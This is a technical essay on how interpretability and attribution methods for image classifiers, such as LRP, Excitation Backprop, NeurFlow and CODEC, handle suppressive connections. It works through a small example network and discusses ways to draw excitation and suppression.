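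CNNVis handles signs better than Summit does. Its main limitation is that it uses only weights, so its lines can't show what happened on a particular image. Averaging the weights also hides the number of connections. A hundred weights of +1 have the same average as a single weight of +1, although together they can excite a target far more.

Units in the same cluster can also have opposite effects on the next layer. CNNVis groups units that have similar average activations across the classes, on the assumption that such units have similar roles, but units that detect similar things don't always affect the next layer in the same way. The separate averages at least make this visible, because if a cluster has strong curves of both colours to the same target cluster, its members may have opposite effects on that target.

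### Grouping units by what they do on one image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also groups units, but it makes new groups for every image. It starts from layer-to-layer attribution, which is gradient × activation with a hidden unit as the target instead of a label. Clicking a channel in its interface shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supported most. This works well for tracing how a detector for a dog's floppy ears became active, but these lists have no obvious place for channels that suppress others.

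The article then considers how to break a layer into parts. Hundreds of channels can already overwhelm a viewer, and tens of thousands of single units are far too many. Adding up each channel over all positions gives fewer numbers, but loses the information about where things happened. The article's solution is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates one large table of numbers by the product of two small ones:

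activations (positions × channels) ≈ S (positions × groups) × C (groups × channels)

Each row of C describes a group by how much each channel belongs to it, and the matching column of S maps where that group is active. No entry may be negative, which suits ReLU activations. The article reports that these groups seem more independent and meaningful than those from a factorisation without this restriction.

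The same method can be applied to attributions to explain what caused the network's behaviour. Because attributions can be negative, the positive and negative ones would need separate columns. *Visualizing Weights* includes an example that factorises both excitatory and inhibitory weights. It takes six detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture and reduces their connections to an earlier layer to two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse. According to the article, such factors can be harder to understand than units. For a detector that responds to a boundary in either direction, one factor mixes the sources for both directions.

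Groups made separately in each layer may not fit together, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes "compatible" groups, which should combine naturally into the groups of a later layer. If the later layer has N groups, the method calculates each earlier unit's attribution to each of those groups. It then splits the unit's activation into N parts, in proportion to the absolute values of the attributions, factorises the enlarged table of activations, and merges the duplicate entries for each channel.

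Because of the absolute value, a unit that strongly suppresses a group gets the same share as one that strongly excites it. Suppose P, Q and R are three later groups of one unit each, with attribution measured at the pre-activation. A's attributions to them are −2, +4 and −4. The absolute values add up to 10, so A's activation of 4 splits into 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6.

| Source | Part for P | Part for Q | Part for R |
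|---|---|---|---|
| A (activation 4) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B (activation 2) | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| C (activation 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A has the same share for Q, which it excites, as for R, which it turns off. It also has the largest share for R, so a group built to be compatible with R would consist mainly of A, the unit that turns R off. Reversing the sign of A's weight to R would leave the table unchanged. One could calculate the signed attribution of each finished group, but a group may contain both exciters and suppressors of the same target, so its line would show only their net effect.

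The article acknowledges doubts and says that someone may find a better formula. A small change would preserve the sign by splitting each activation into 2N parts instead of N, with one part for exciting each later group and one for suppressing it. All the parts would still be non-negative, so the factorisation would work as before. A's activation would become 0.8 for suppressing P, 1.6 for exciting Q and 1.6 for suppressing R.

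### Scoring links in automatically built circuits

Two more recent methods trace links through several layers to build a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for part of what a network does. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, describe each target channel by the 50 image patches that activate it most. They look for the sources whose removal would change that set of patches the most. Testing every combination would take too long, so they score each source with integrated gradients, add up the scores over the 50 patches, and keep the 16 sources with the largest absolute scores. The weight of a link is then

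link weight = source's score ÷ sum of the absolute scores of all the sources kept

The absolute value affects only the selection and the scaling, so each link keeps its sign. If P's scores were the contributions from the small network, its links would be −0.29 from A, +0.57 from B and +0.14 from C. NeurFlow also sorts the target's patches into clusters of similar images and gives each source a separate link per cluster. So a source that excites the target on one kind of image and suppresses it on another can have two links with opposite signs.

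NeurFlow loses some of this information when it combines units into groups, because it sums the signed weights to get the link between two groups. A's link to Q is +0.67 and B's is −0.33, so if A and B form a group, the group's link is +0.33 and it looks like a mild exciter.

The choice of patches probably causes a bigger loss, because a target's suppressors are likely to be inactive on the patches that activate it most. For example, a unit that stops a dog detector from responding to cats would have an activation close to zero on the detector's top patches, and so a score close to zero. NeurFlow could then leave the unit out, even though removing the unit from the network might bring cats into the detector's top 50.

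Cao and colleagues tested their selection on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Switching off the selected units in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced its accuracy to almost zero, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. They also removed random combinations of sources and compared the change in the target's top patches with the combined size of the scores. For single sources, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and it fell as the combinations grew. This is good evidence that the scores pick out important links, but not that their signs are right, because the comparison used absolute values.

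NeurFlow also compared its selection with keeping the sources with the largest weights. Removing the 16 sources NeurFlow selected replaced more of the target's top patches than removing those with the largest weights, by about 8 percentage points in ResNet50 and about 1 in GoogLeNet. For adjacent layers, ranking sources by weight can therefore come close to a much more elaborate method.

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi score links by removal, with a baseline of zero. They want only positive relationships, so they change any negative score to zero. A's removal effects of −2, +2 and −2 on P, Q and R would become scores of 0, 2 and 0. B and C would each have a nonzero score only for P, 3 for B and 1 for C. The circuit could contain A→Q, B→P and C→P, but none of the three suppressive connections.

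A second rule would probably exclude many suppressors even without this step. To be linked, a source and a target must share enough top-activating images, and a suppressor and its target will often be most active on different images.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 random ImageNet photographs and four convolutional networks. Before any removal, the average score for the output label was about 18.2. Zeroing the units in the circuits lowered it by about 8.6, compared with 2.35 for the same number of random units and less than 2 for units outside the circuits, so the circuits contain units that the output depends on. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet50, deleting the highest-scoring links reduced performance, and adding them back restored it. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, but they could not judge connections that the drawings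 left out.

An example from Kwon and colleagues shows why the missing lines matter. ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. When they zeroed a circuit of units related to soccer balls, the score for "schipperke" rose, so those units had been suppressing the correct answer. They could see this in the output, but their links between layers would have recorded such an effect as zero.

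### Ranking excitation and suppression separately

For a single image, the safest approach is to calculate the signed contributions, rank the positive and negative ones separately, and show the largest of each. The number of connections shown can be fixed in advance, or connections can be added until they cover a chosen share of each total, such as 80%. Summit chooses active channels in a similar way, adding the most active ones until they reach a set share of the total activation. A share is usually better than a fixed number because excitation and suppression may be spread over very different numbers of connections.

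Under any rule, the caption should give the shares of excitation and suppression shown. For the five connections in the second row of the table of rules, it could read: "Shown: 73% of excitation and 100% of suppression, relative to a baseline of zero." If the drawing is about particular targets, the caption should give both shares for each target. For example, those five connections include A's suppression of R but none of the excitation that R receives from B and C. A reader would see that A suppresses R but could not tell that R would have been active without A.

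A line between two groups should likewise show a positive and a negative total. If there is room for only one number, the net effect is acceptable as long as the caption gives both totals, because a net effect of +1 could come from a single weak connection or from totals of +50 and −49.

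## Weighting each activation by its effect on the next layer

Even a short list of connections puts many lines on the page. A simpler picture shows only the source units, and replaces each unit's activation with a signed score. To get the score, multiply the activation by a weighted sum of the unit's outgoing weights:

score of source i = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from source i to target j, and gⱼ determines how much target j counts. ReLU activations are never negative, so the score has the same sign as the sum. A unit that excites some targets and suppresses others can get a score of either sign, depending on the g's.

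### Four ways to weight the targets

The table gives the scores of A, B and C for four choices of g.

| How much each target counts | g for P, Q, R | A | B | C | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets equally (plain sum) | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | +3 | +2 | 3, the total pre-activation |
| Active targets only | 1, 1, 0 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 5, the total activation |
| By the target's activation | 3, 2, 0 | +2 | +8 | +3 | 13, the sum of the squared activations |
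| By the target's gradient to the output | 2, −1, 0 | −8 | +10 | +2 | 4, the output |

The plain sum shows whether a unit pushes the next layer up or down overall. A's outgoing weights add up to −0.5, so its score is 4 × −0.5 = −2. The plain sum is the only one of the four rules that includes A's suppression of R. However, it counts lowering one target's pre-activation from −5 to −9 as much as lowering another's from 9 to 5, although only the second drop changes what the next layer outputs.

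Counting only the active targets shows how much of the next layer's total activation comes from each source. A's score becomes +2, because R drops out and A excites Q more than it suppresses P. But the layer would be more active without A. P would be 5, Q would be 0 and R would be 2, for a total of 7 instead of 5. A still gets a positive score because the rule leaves out R, which A turned off.

Weighting the targets by their activations shows whether a source supports the currently strongest pattern in the next layer. B gets +8, mainly because it excites P, the most active target. A suppresses P (−2 × 3 = −6) but excites Q (+4 × 2 = +8), so it gets +2.

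The last rule, gradient × activation with the output as the target, shows whether a unit raises or lowers the network's output. P counts +2 and Q counts −1, their weights in the output, and R counts 0 because it is off. A's score is −8 because it suppresses P, which raises the output, and excites Q, which lowers it. The sign no longer describes A's effect on the next layer. For example, A excites Q, but this contributes −4 to the score.

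C is positive in every row because it suppresses nothing and both of its targets raise the output. The choice of rule matters most for units like A, whose connections have both signs, as do those of nearly all units in ordinary networks. To show a unit's effect on the next layer, the plain sum is the best starting point, ideally split into separate totals for excitation and suppression. A's totals are +4 and −6, B's are +5 and −2, and C's are +2 and 0. If some target channels usually have much larger activations than others, it also makes sense to divide each contribution by the target's typical activation, so that a few channels don't dominate the sum.

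### InterActive

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *InterActive*, reweight activations by a later layer for a practical purpose. They use the activations of a trained classifier, the 19-layer VGG-19, as descriptions of new images, and want to improve those descriptions. A unit in an early or middle layer responds to a small patch of the image, so it may respond in the same way to blue sky and to the water of a swimming pool. Later layers combine information from a larger area. The method has four steps:

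1. Run the image through the network and choose a supervising layer, which is either the next layer or the last hidden layer.
2. Average each of the supervising layer's channels over all positions, and assign the averages x a probability f = C × exp(−Σ xₖᵖ), where C is a constant and p is 1 or 2. This formula makes large activations rare, as they were on the 30,607 photographs that Xie and colleagues examined.
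3. Calculate how quickly the logarithm of f changes with the weight of each connection. Xie and colleagues call this the connection's activeness.
4. Add up the activeness of each source's outgoing connections, and use the total in place of the source's activation.

The total equals the source's activation multiplied by the summed importance of the active targets it connects to. If the next layer is the supervisor and p is 1, all active targets are equally important, so the sum counts them. If p is 2, a target's importance is proportional to its channel's average activation.

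These are the g's from the second and third rows of the table, but the weights w have disappeared because a target's pre-activation contains the product w × a, whose derivative with respect to w is a. In the small network, A, B and C would get 8, 4 and 2 with p = 1, and 20, 10 and 5 with p = 2, ignoring a constant factor. Every source's activation is multiplied by the same number, whether the source excites or suppresses its targets. In a convolutional layer, this number varies with position but is the same for all channels at a position. InterActive can therefore highlight a region of the image, but it can't separate exciters from suppressors. With the last hidden layer as supervisor, the signs of later weights affect the importance of each target, but the weight between the source and its target is still missing.

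Xie and colleagues found that supervision from the next layer was "quite sensitive to small noises". In the early layers it tended to pick out high-contrast edges, and sometimes the background received more weight than the object. Supervision from the last hidden layer gave stable maps centred on the main object. They then trained a simple classifier on the reweighted activations. These are its accuracies on a set of photographs of 200 bird species:

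| Activations used | From a middle layer (pool-4) | From a late layer (conv-5-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, averaged over positions | 28.6% | 55.4% |
| Next layer, counting active targets (p = 1) | 28.4% | 67.6% |
| Next layer, weighted by activation (p = 2) | 37.5% | 73.1% |
| Last hidden layer (p = 2) | 59.3% | 69.8% |

In the middle layer, counting the active targets did not improve on the original activations, and using the last hidden layer worked far better than using the next one. In the late layer, the next layer did better, probably because it is already close to the top of the network. InterActive leaves out the connecting weights, so its noisy maps aren't direct evidence that signed next-layer scores are noisy too, but they do suggest a limit on what any next-layer score can show. In the early layers, the next layer mostly detects edges and textures, and a unit's effect on those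 is weak evidence of what matters in the picture.

### Excitation Backprop

Other methods start from a label and work backwards through the network to find the parts of the image that support it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, do this with a random walk. The walk starts at the label's output unit, moves to one of that unit's sources, then to one of that source's own sources, and so on. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. From any target, the probability of moving to a given source is

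a × w ÷ (the sum of a × w over all sources with positive weights), if w is positive

0, if w is negative

Zhang and colleagues leave out negative weights because they want the walk to find the reasons a target is active. They assume that activations are never negative and that a higher activation means more confidence that a feature is present. Under these assumptions, an active source with a negative weight can only count against its target. Negative values would also make no sense as probabilities.

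In the small network, the walk starts at the output, where P contributes +6, Q contributes −2 and R contributes 0. It can only move to P, because only P's contribution is positive. P's positive contributions are 4 from B and 1 from C, so B scores 0.8, C scores 0.2 and A scores 0. A would also score 0 if it were inactive, so a reader can't tell a strong suppressor from an inactive unit. The reader also can't tell how much P was suppressed. If A subtracted 4 from P instead of 2, P would fall from 3 to 1, but B and C would still score 0.8 and 0.2.

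This can make the maps for different labels too similar. On a photograph containing a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version. It creates an extra "non-elephant" output by reversing the sign of every weight into the "elephant" output, runs the walk from both outputs, and subtracts the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map.

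Reversing the output weights in the small network makes Q the only target the walk can reach. Only A contributes positively to Q, so A gets a score of 1 for the opposite label. Subtracting this from the original scores gives −1 for A, +0.8 for B and +0.2 for C. The contrast restores the part of A's negative effect on the output that goes through Q. It doesn't restore A's suppression of P, because the method reverses only the weights into the output and still drops the negative weights between the hidden layers. The final step then sets all negative scores to zero, so A disappears from the map again.

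Zhang and colleagues tested whether the highest point of each map fell on the labelled object. With GoogLeNet and the COCO photographs, which often contain several kinds of object, the contrast raised accuracy from 43.6% to 53.8%. But when they used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive maps usually highlight only an object's most distinctive part. The method isn't designed to identify the units that suppress a label, and neither test measures whether it does.

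### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from an output, but some of its rules keep the negative contributions. It gives the output a relevance equal to its value, 4 in the small network, and then divides each unit's relevance among its sources in proportion to their contributions. With ordinary signed shares, P has a relevance of 6 and Q has −2. A contributes −2 to P's pre-activation of 3, so it gets −2/3 of P's relevance, which is −4. It contributes 4 to Q's pre-activation of 2, so it gets twice Q's relevance, which is also −4. A's total relevance is therefore −8, the same result as the last of the four rules in the table. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that this version of LRP always equals gradient × input in networks made of linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling.

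The αβ rule treats excitation and suppression separately. As *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) sets it out, a source's relevance is

Σⱼ (α × source's share of j's excitation − β × source's share of j's suppression) × relevance of j

where α − β = 1, so that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. (Biases can absorb some of it, but the small network has none.) With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores suppression and becomes the same as Excitation Backprop.

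With α = 2 and β = 1, P is the only exciter of the output and gets a relevance of 2 × 4 = 8, while Q is the only suppressor and gets −4. B and C supply 80% and 20% of P's excitation, so they get 12.8 and 3.2 of the 2 × 8 = 16 assigned to P's exciters. A supplies all of P's suppression and gets −8. Q's relevance is negative, so its exciter A gets another −8 and its suppressor B gets +4.

| Rule | A | B | C |
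|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with signed shares | −8 | +10 | +2 |
| αβ rule, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| αβ rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | −16 | +16.8 | +3.2 |

Each row adds up to the output of 4. The αβ rule with α = 2 shows A as negative, but it is a poor choice for comparing the strength of suppressors, because a target's suppressors always divide the same share between them, however weak they are. If A took only 0.2 away from P, it would still get the whole share as P's only suppressor, so a tiny negative contribution can produce a large negative relevance. Software often adds a small constant to the totals, which reduces the problem.

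### Why negative values matter over many layers

Leaving out suppression also affects the positive scores. Sixt and colleagues prove that if a method multiplies matrices with no negative entries, one for each layer, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix under fairly general conditions. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the map looks the same whichever label the calculation starts from.

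For example, suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. One label starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the first unit has 80% of the relevance for one label and 40% for the other, so the gap between the labels has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 40. It shrinks by the same factor in each layer, and after five layers it is about one percentage point. Negative shares can prevent this shrinking. If each unit passed 150% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and −50% to the other, the gap would double in every layer.

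Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. On VGG-16, the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 didn't solve the problem, and much larger values gave noisy maps. Of the modified backward methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as they pass through a layer, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT had the same problem.

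*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes the positive-only rule and two similar methods, Guided Backprop and RectGrad, as forms of one "negative filtering rule". All three produce maps that resemble the input image even for an untrained network with random weights. A clear picture of the object is therefore weak evidence that a map shows how the network reached its answer.

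A score that covers only two adjacent layers doesn't have this problem, because it uses a single weight matrix. Positive-only scores between two layers still hide the neurons that suppress the next layer, but they don't make all labels look the same.

### The game-theoretic framework

*Playing the Network Backward* tracks sign by describing the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves toward the input one unit at a time, and it is more likely to follow large weights. The turn passes to the opponent only when play crosses a negative weight. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can continue or stop, and play stops at units that are off.

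The player whose turn it is at the end of a route shows the route's sign. A route raises the output if it crosses an even number of negative weights and lowers it if the number is odd. In the small network, the route from the output to B through Q crosses two negative weights, both −1. B suppresses Q, which lowers the output, so B raises the output along this route. A's two open routes, through P and through Q, each cross one negative weight, so both lower the output.

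For each unit, adding up the routes that end with each player gives two nonnegative totals. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that the gradient is the difference between them. A similar game with different rules for choosing routes gives the αβ rule. The two totals are useful for the same reason as separate totals of excitation and suppression. However, they describe the unit's effect on the output rather than on the next layer.

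The framework also helps explain the problem that Sixt and colleagues found. The paper reports tests in which the weights of trained networks were randomised layer by layer, starting from the output. The distribution of routes changed sharply as soon as the first of these layers was randomised, while some of the maps kept much of their structure. The routes therefore contain at least some information about later layers that is lost when the method adds the routes up into one map.

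The paper adjusts the game to favour the strongest routes and tests the result on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies images by dividing them into patches. On 565 test images, the adjusted method's maps scored 0.711 for matching the outline of the labelled object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. Some LRP rules did better on a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's score fell, so matching the outline more closely did not make a map a more accurate account of what the network used. The paper also cautions that a network's structure doesn't determine a single game, so other games could describe the same calculation differently.

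### CODEC

Melander and colleagues presented CODEC (short for contribution decomposition) at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The method measures each unit's signed effect on the output over a large set of images. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through ResNet-50 and used integrated gradients to calculate how much every hidden unit contributed to the top logit, which is the network's highest label score before it converts the scores into probabilities. They added up the contributions in each channel to get one number per channel per image.

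For A, B and C, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives −8, +10 and +2, the same as the fourth rule, because the small network has no biases. CODEC's signs refer to the output rather than the next layer because its target is the top logit, which changes from image to image. A channel with a positive contribution on a photograph of a panda raises the score for "panda" if that is the network's answer, but the same channel may lower the score for "violin" on another photograph. If the network mislabels an image, a positive contribution supports the wrong label. To get signs for the next layer, a researcher would have to replace the top logit with a unit in that layer, or with a total such as the layer's summed pre-activation.

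Melander and colleagues found that contributions were sparser than activations at every depth and became sparser in later layers. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero value. Many channels are active on a typical photograph, but only a few have much effect on the network's answer. A picture that sizes channels by activation therefore gives a lot of space to channels that hardly affect the result.

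Melander and colleagues also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In the early layers these totals were closely correlated, so a channel that strongly raised the top logit from some positions usually lowered it strongly from others. The correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which tend to be similar across neighbouring parts of an image, and that opposing contributions may remove this redundancy, as they do in the retina. If a figure shows only one net score per channel, a score close to zero in an early layer may therefore belong to a channel with large effects in both directions, though the net score loses less information in later layers.

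Channels seldom act alone, so CODEC then identifies groups of channels that contribute together, which Melander and colleagues call modes. It finds these modes with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input, here the channels' contributions, from a few components at a time. In the middle layers, these modes matched ImageNet's labels more closely than modes from the same kind of autoencoder trained on activations.

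They tested the modes by switching channels off. For a chosen label, they found the modes that correlated with it best and either removed the channels with the highest weights in those modes (ablation) or kept only those channels (preservation). For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other labels. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and almost nothing else. Across ImageNet's 1,000 labels, selecting channels by contribution identified the necessary ones more reliably than selecting them by activation, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a label completely. Ablation became sharply more effective between blocks 6 and 7. In another experiment, removing the channels associated with dogs from later layers stopped the network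 from recognising dogs but left other classes largely unaffected.

This is strong evidence that contributions identify the channels a label depends on better than activations do. The evidence on suppression is weaker, because Melander and colleagues built the modes from positive contributions only. When they removed channels that support a label, accuracy on that label fell, but they didn't test whether removing the channels with the most negative contributions would raise the label's score.

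Results from the vision transformer ViT-B suggest more directly that selecting features by activation can pick out suppressors. In the deeper half of the network, removing the features whose activations best matched a label harmed other labels more than the label itself. Melander and colleagues take this to mean that some features carry information about a label while working against it, perhaps as inhibitory neurons in the eye respond to a feature and reduce the response to it. They repeated the test only six times per layer, with ten labels each time and ten images per label. They also summed contributions over all the patches of an image, as they had over positions in ResNet-50, and acknowledge that this may not suit transformers.

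## Drawing excitation and suppression

A drawing of two layers has to show how active each unit is, whether it raises or lowers its targets, and by how much. A single visual property can't show all of this without losing information. A common solution is to draw each unit as a square, with its area showing the activation and its colour showing the direction and strength of its effect.

### Size, colour and scale

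The square's area, not its side length, should be proportional to the activation. A's activation is four times C's, so drawing the sides in that ratio would give A's square sixteen times the area of C's.

The natural choice for the effect is a diverging colour scale, which has a different colour at each end and fades to white in the middle. White has to mean zero, but plotting software often fits the scale to the smallest and largest values in the data, which moves the midpoint. The plain sums of the contributions from A, B and C are −2, +3 and +2. A scale fitted to them would run from −2 to +3, with white at +0.5, so a unit with no effect would look pale blue. Setting the limits to −3 and +3 puts white at zero.

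The colours aren't standardised. CNNVis draws positive weights in green and negative ones in red, while Liu and colleagues use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones, so a reader who doesn't check the legend may misread red. Red and blue are the safer pair, because many colour-blind people can't easily tell red from green.

The scale should also stay the same from image to image. The small network has no biases, so if a faint photograph gave A, B and C activations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, every contribution would be a tenth of its usual size. With a separate scale for each image, the faint photograph would produce the same picture as the original. A shared scale shows the difference, although one extreme image can make all the others look washed out. One remedy is to cap the scale at a high percentile and mark the values above it.

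Lines between units can show the size of a contribution by their width and its sign by their colour. Liu and colleagues draw a model of the mouse retina this way. The model has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so there are 256 routes through one channel in each layer. They group routes whose contributions vary together over time and draw each group separately, leaving out routes whose contribution is below 5% of the group's largest. The four main groups still have 15, 45, 59 and 70 lines. A reader could easily assume that width shows the weight between the layers, so the caption specifies that it shows the route's contribution.

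They also show each group as a 16 × 16 grid of coloured cells, one for each pair of channels. The cells don't overlap, so a grid suits dense connections better than lines do. But a signal is harder to follow through several layers, because each further layer needs another grid.

### Why one colour hides cancellation

Colouring units by their net effect can make very different units look equally weak. Unit A sends out +4 and −6, for a net effect of −2, while unit C sends out only +2. On a diverging scale, A would be pale blue and C an equally pale red, although A's contributions total 10 in absolute value and C's total only 2.

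Inputs to a target can also cancel. If A's activation were 2 instead of 4, Q would receive +2 from A and −2 from B, while R would receive +1 from B, +1 from C and −2 from A. Both would have a net input of zero, so both would be white, like a unit with no connections.

Cancellation of this kind can be the main thing a network does. Liu and colleagues give an example from the retina, where edges stand out because inhibition cancels excitation in the uniform parts of the image. A map of net effects would show the edges correctly but leave the uniform parts blank, so it would not show how the retina produces the edges.

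The remedy is to draw two bars for each unit, one for total excitation and one for total suppression. In a convolutional layer, this requires separating positive and negative contributions before summing over positions, as Melander and colleagues do, because the two totals can't be recovered from the combined sum.

Two lines can replace the two bars when the input changes over time. Liu and colleagues plot the summed positive contributions to a retinal cell in red, the summed negative ones in blue and the total in black. They also plot the strongest individual routes, where the inhibitory routes become active briefly, just as the excitatory ones peak. They take this as a sign that inhibition sharpens the cell's bursts of firing instead of suppressing the cell all the time, a distinction the total alone could not show.

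### A complete picture of the small network

In the small network, R receives +2 but is silent because it also receives −4. R needs to look different from a target that receives nothing, so the diagram below adds a fourth target, S, whose weights are all zero. Each mark in the diagram represents one unit of contribution to a target.

```
      suppression | excitation     sum   activation
P              −− | +++++          +3        3
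Q              −− | ++++           +2        2
R            −−−− | ++             −2        0
S                 |                 0        0
```

R and S have the same activation, so both would be blank in a picture of activations. In this drawing, R has the longest suppression bar of the four, and S has no bars.

A full picture of the network would have the sources on the left, the targets in the middle and the output on the right:

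- **Sources.** A, B and C are grey squares with areas of 4, 2 and 1. Grey keeps the activation separate from the effect. Next to each square, a red bar shows how much excitation the unit sends out and a blue bar shows how much suppression: 4 and 6 for A, 5 and 2 for B, 2 and 0 for C.
- **Lines to the targets.** Eight lines connect the sources to P, Q and R, red for positive and blue for negative. The widest are A→Q, B→P and A→R. C→Q has no line because its weight is zero.
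- **Targets.** Each target has the two bars from the diagram, a black tick at their sum, and a grey square for its activation. R's square is an empty outline.
- **Output.** A red line of width 6 arrives from P and a blue line of width 2 from Q. R's weight to the output is +2, but R sends nothing on this image, so its line is thin and dotted. The output's bars are +6 and −2, with the tick at 4.
- **Scale and caption.** All the bars use one scale, which runs from −6 to +6. The caption could read: "Contributions before ReLU on one image, relative to a baseline of zero. All nonzero contributions shown."

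A reader can use this picture to work out by eye what removing a connection would do. For example, covering the blue line from A to R leaves R with +2 and no suppression.

With 500 sources and 500 targets, the squares and bars would still fit on a large screen, but the lines would have to stay hidden until the reader selected a unit. The bars should then include all of the unit's contributions, even those too small to get a line.

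### Weight diagrams

Names like A and R mean something only because the example defines them. In a trained network, a red line from channel 89 to channel 345 is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the two channels detect. *Visualizing Weights* labels each channel with a feature visualisation, an image that a computer has adjusted step by step until it activates the channel strongly. The article compares these images to the variable names that someone reconstructing a program from its compiled code has to supply before the code makes sense.

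With the labels in place, the article draws the kernel between a source and a target as a small grid of coloured cells, one for each position. It repeats the grid in the same layout for other sources, a technique designers call "small multiples". For two families of related channels, the article arranges the grids in a table, with one family in the rows and the other in the columns.

A table of this kind makes the curve detectors of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) fairly easy to read. *Zoom In* describes how one layer's simple curve detectors feed the more selective ones in a later layer. If the source and target prefer similar orientations, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by zero or slightly negative ones. The target responds to a piece of the curve at each point along it. If the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern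 in the grid rotates with the target's preferred orientation.

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers explore such diagrams by clicking on a channel's image, which brings up its weights to 50 neurons in the previous layer. Some of the connections run through a narrow intermediate layer, and for those the article shows the product of the two sets of weights. (The same trick works across more layers, but opposite effects can then cancel.)

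When a target has too many sources to draw a grid for each, factoring the weights saves space. *Visualizing Weights* factorises the weights of six texture-boundary detectors, so a reader can look at two grids per detector instead of one for every source. The article also lists five channels for each factor, with strengths from 0.93 to 0.55 for fine texture and from 0.44 to 0.34 for coarse texture. None of these channels dominates its factor, so a list of one or two top sources would have been a poor summary.

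The article's simplest method also factors the weights, reducing all of a neuron's incoming weights to three factors and displaying them as the red, green and blue of a single small image. This takes little work and reveals spatial structure, such as the horizontal bands that appear in the last few layers of some networks. But the colours identify the factors, so they can't be read as excitation or suppression.

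All these diagrams show only weights. Multiplying each cell by the source neuron's activation at that position shows how strongly the neuron excited or suppressed the next layer on a particular photograph.

### Reading the car detector

A channel in mixed4c, one of InceptionV1's middle layers, detects cars. *Visualizing Weights* makes a feature visualisation for each position in the channel's kernel, showing what all the weights at that position together respond to. These form a grid of small pictures with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

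A feature visualisation shows what a set of weights responds to, but not what suppresses that response. The signed weights show that windows at the bottom and wheels at the top inhibit the detector.

A simplified version shows why the negative half matters. Suppose the kernel has only two positions, above and below. The window channel has weights of +1 above and −1 below, and the wheel channel has −1 above and +1 below. The window channel's activation is 3 wherever windows appear, and the wheel channel's is 2 wherever wheels appear.

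| Image | Excitation | Suppression | Activation | Activation without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| An office block, with windows above and below | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| A jumble of windows and wheels in both places | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| A car upside down | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With only the positive weights, the detector would respond to the jumble as strongly as to a car. The negative weights make it a detector of cars instead of car parts. The conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues more generally that explaining a detector by its parts, such as a rabbit detector by ears and legs, is incomplete, since about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative.

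The upside-down car in the last row has the lowest sum of the four, but the negative weights make no difference to the activation on that image. The office block is more useful for understanding the suppression.

### Why the least activating images explain little

Hamblin and colleagues focus on this problem in their study of suppression, which appeared at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to reconstruct a network's internal workings. They begin by observing that the standard tools suit excitation better than inhibition because ReLU treats the two differently.

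To see what excites a unit, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. The images with the lowest pre-activation are a less reliable guide to what suppresses it. ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so these images needn't have anything in common that matters to the network. They may contain many features that have negative weights but nothing that would otherwise excite the unit.

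The argument depends on activity having a floor at zero, but many biological neurons have a resting firing rate above zero, so their activity can fall as well as rise. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from 453 neurons in V1, an early visual area, and 394 in V4, a later one, in macaque monkeys. They trained a deep network to imitate each neuron, kept the models that predicted responses well enough (443 for V1 and 205 for V4), and ran 1.2 million photographs through them. Many of the neurons fired at a moderate rate even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen. One kind of feature raised their firing above that rate, and a different kind lowered it.

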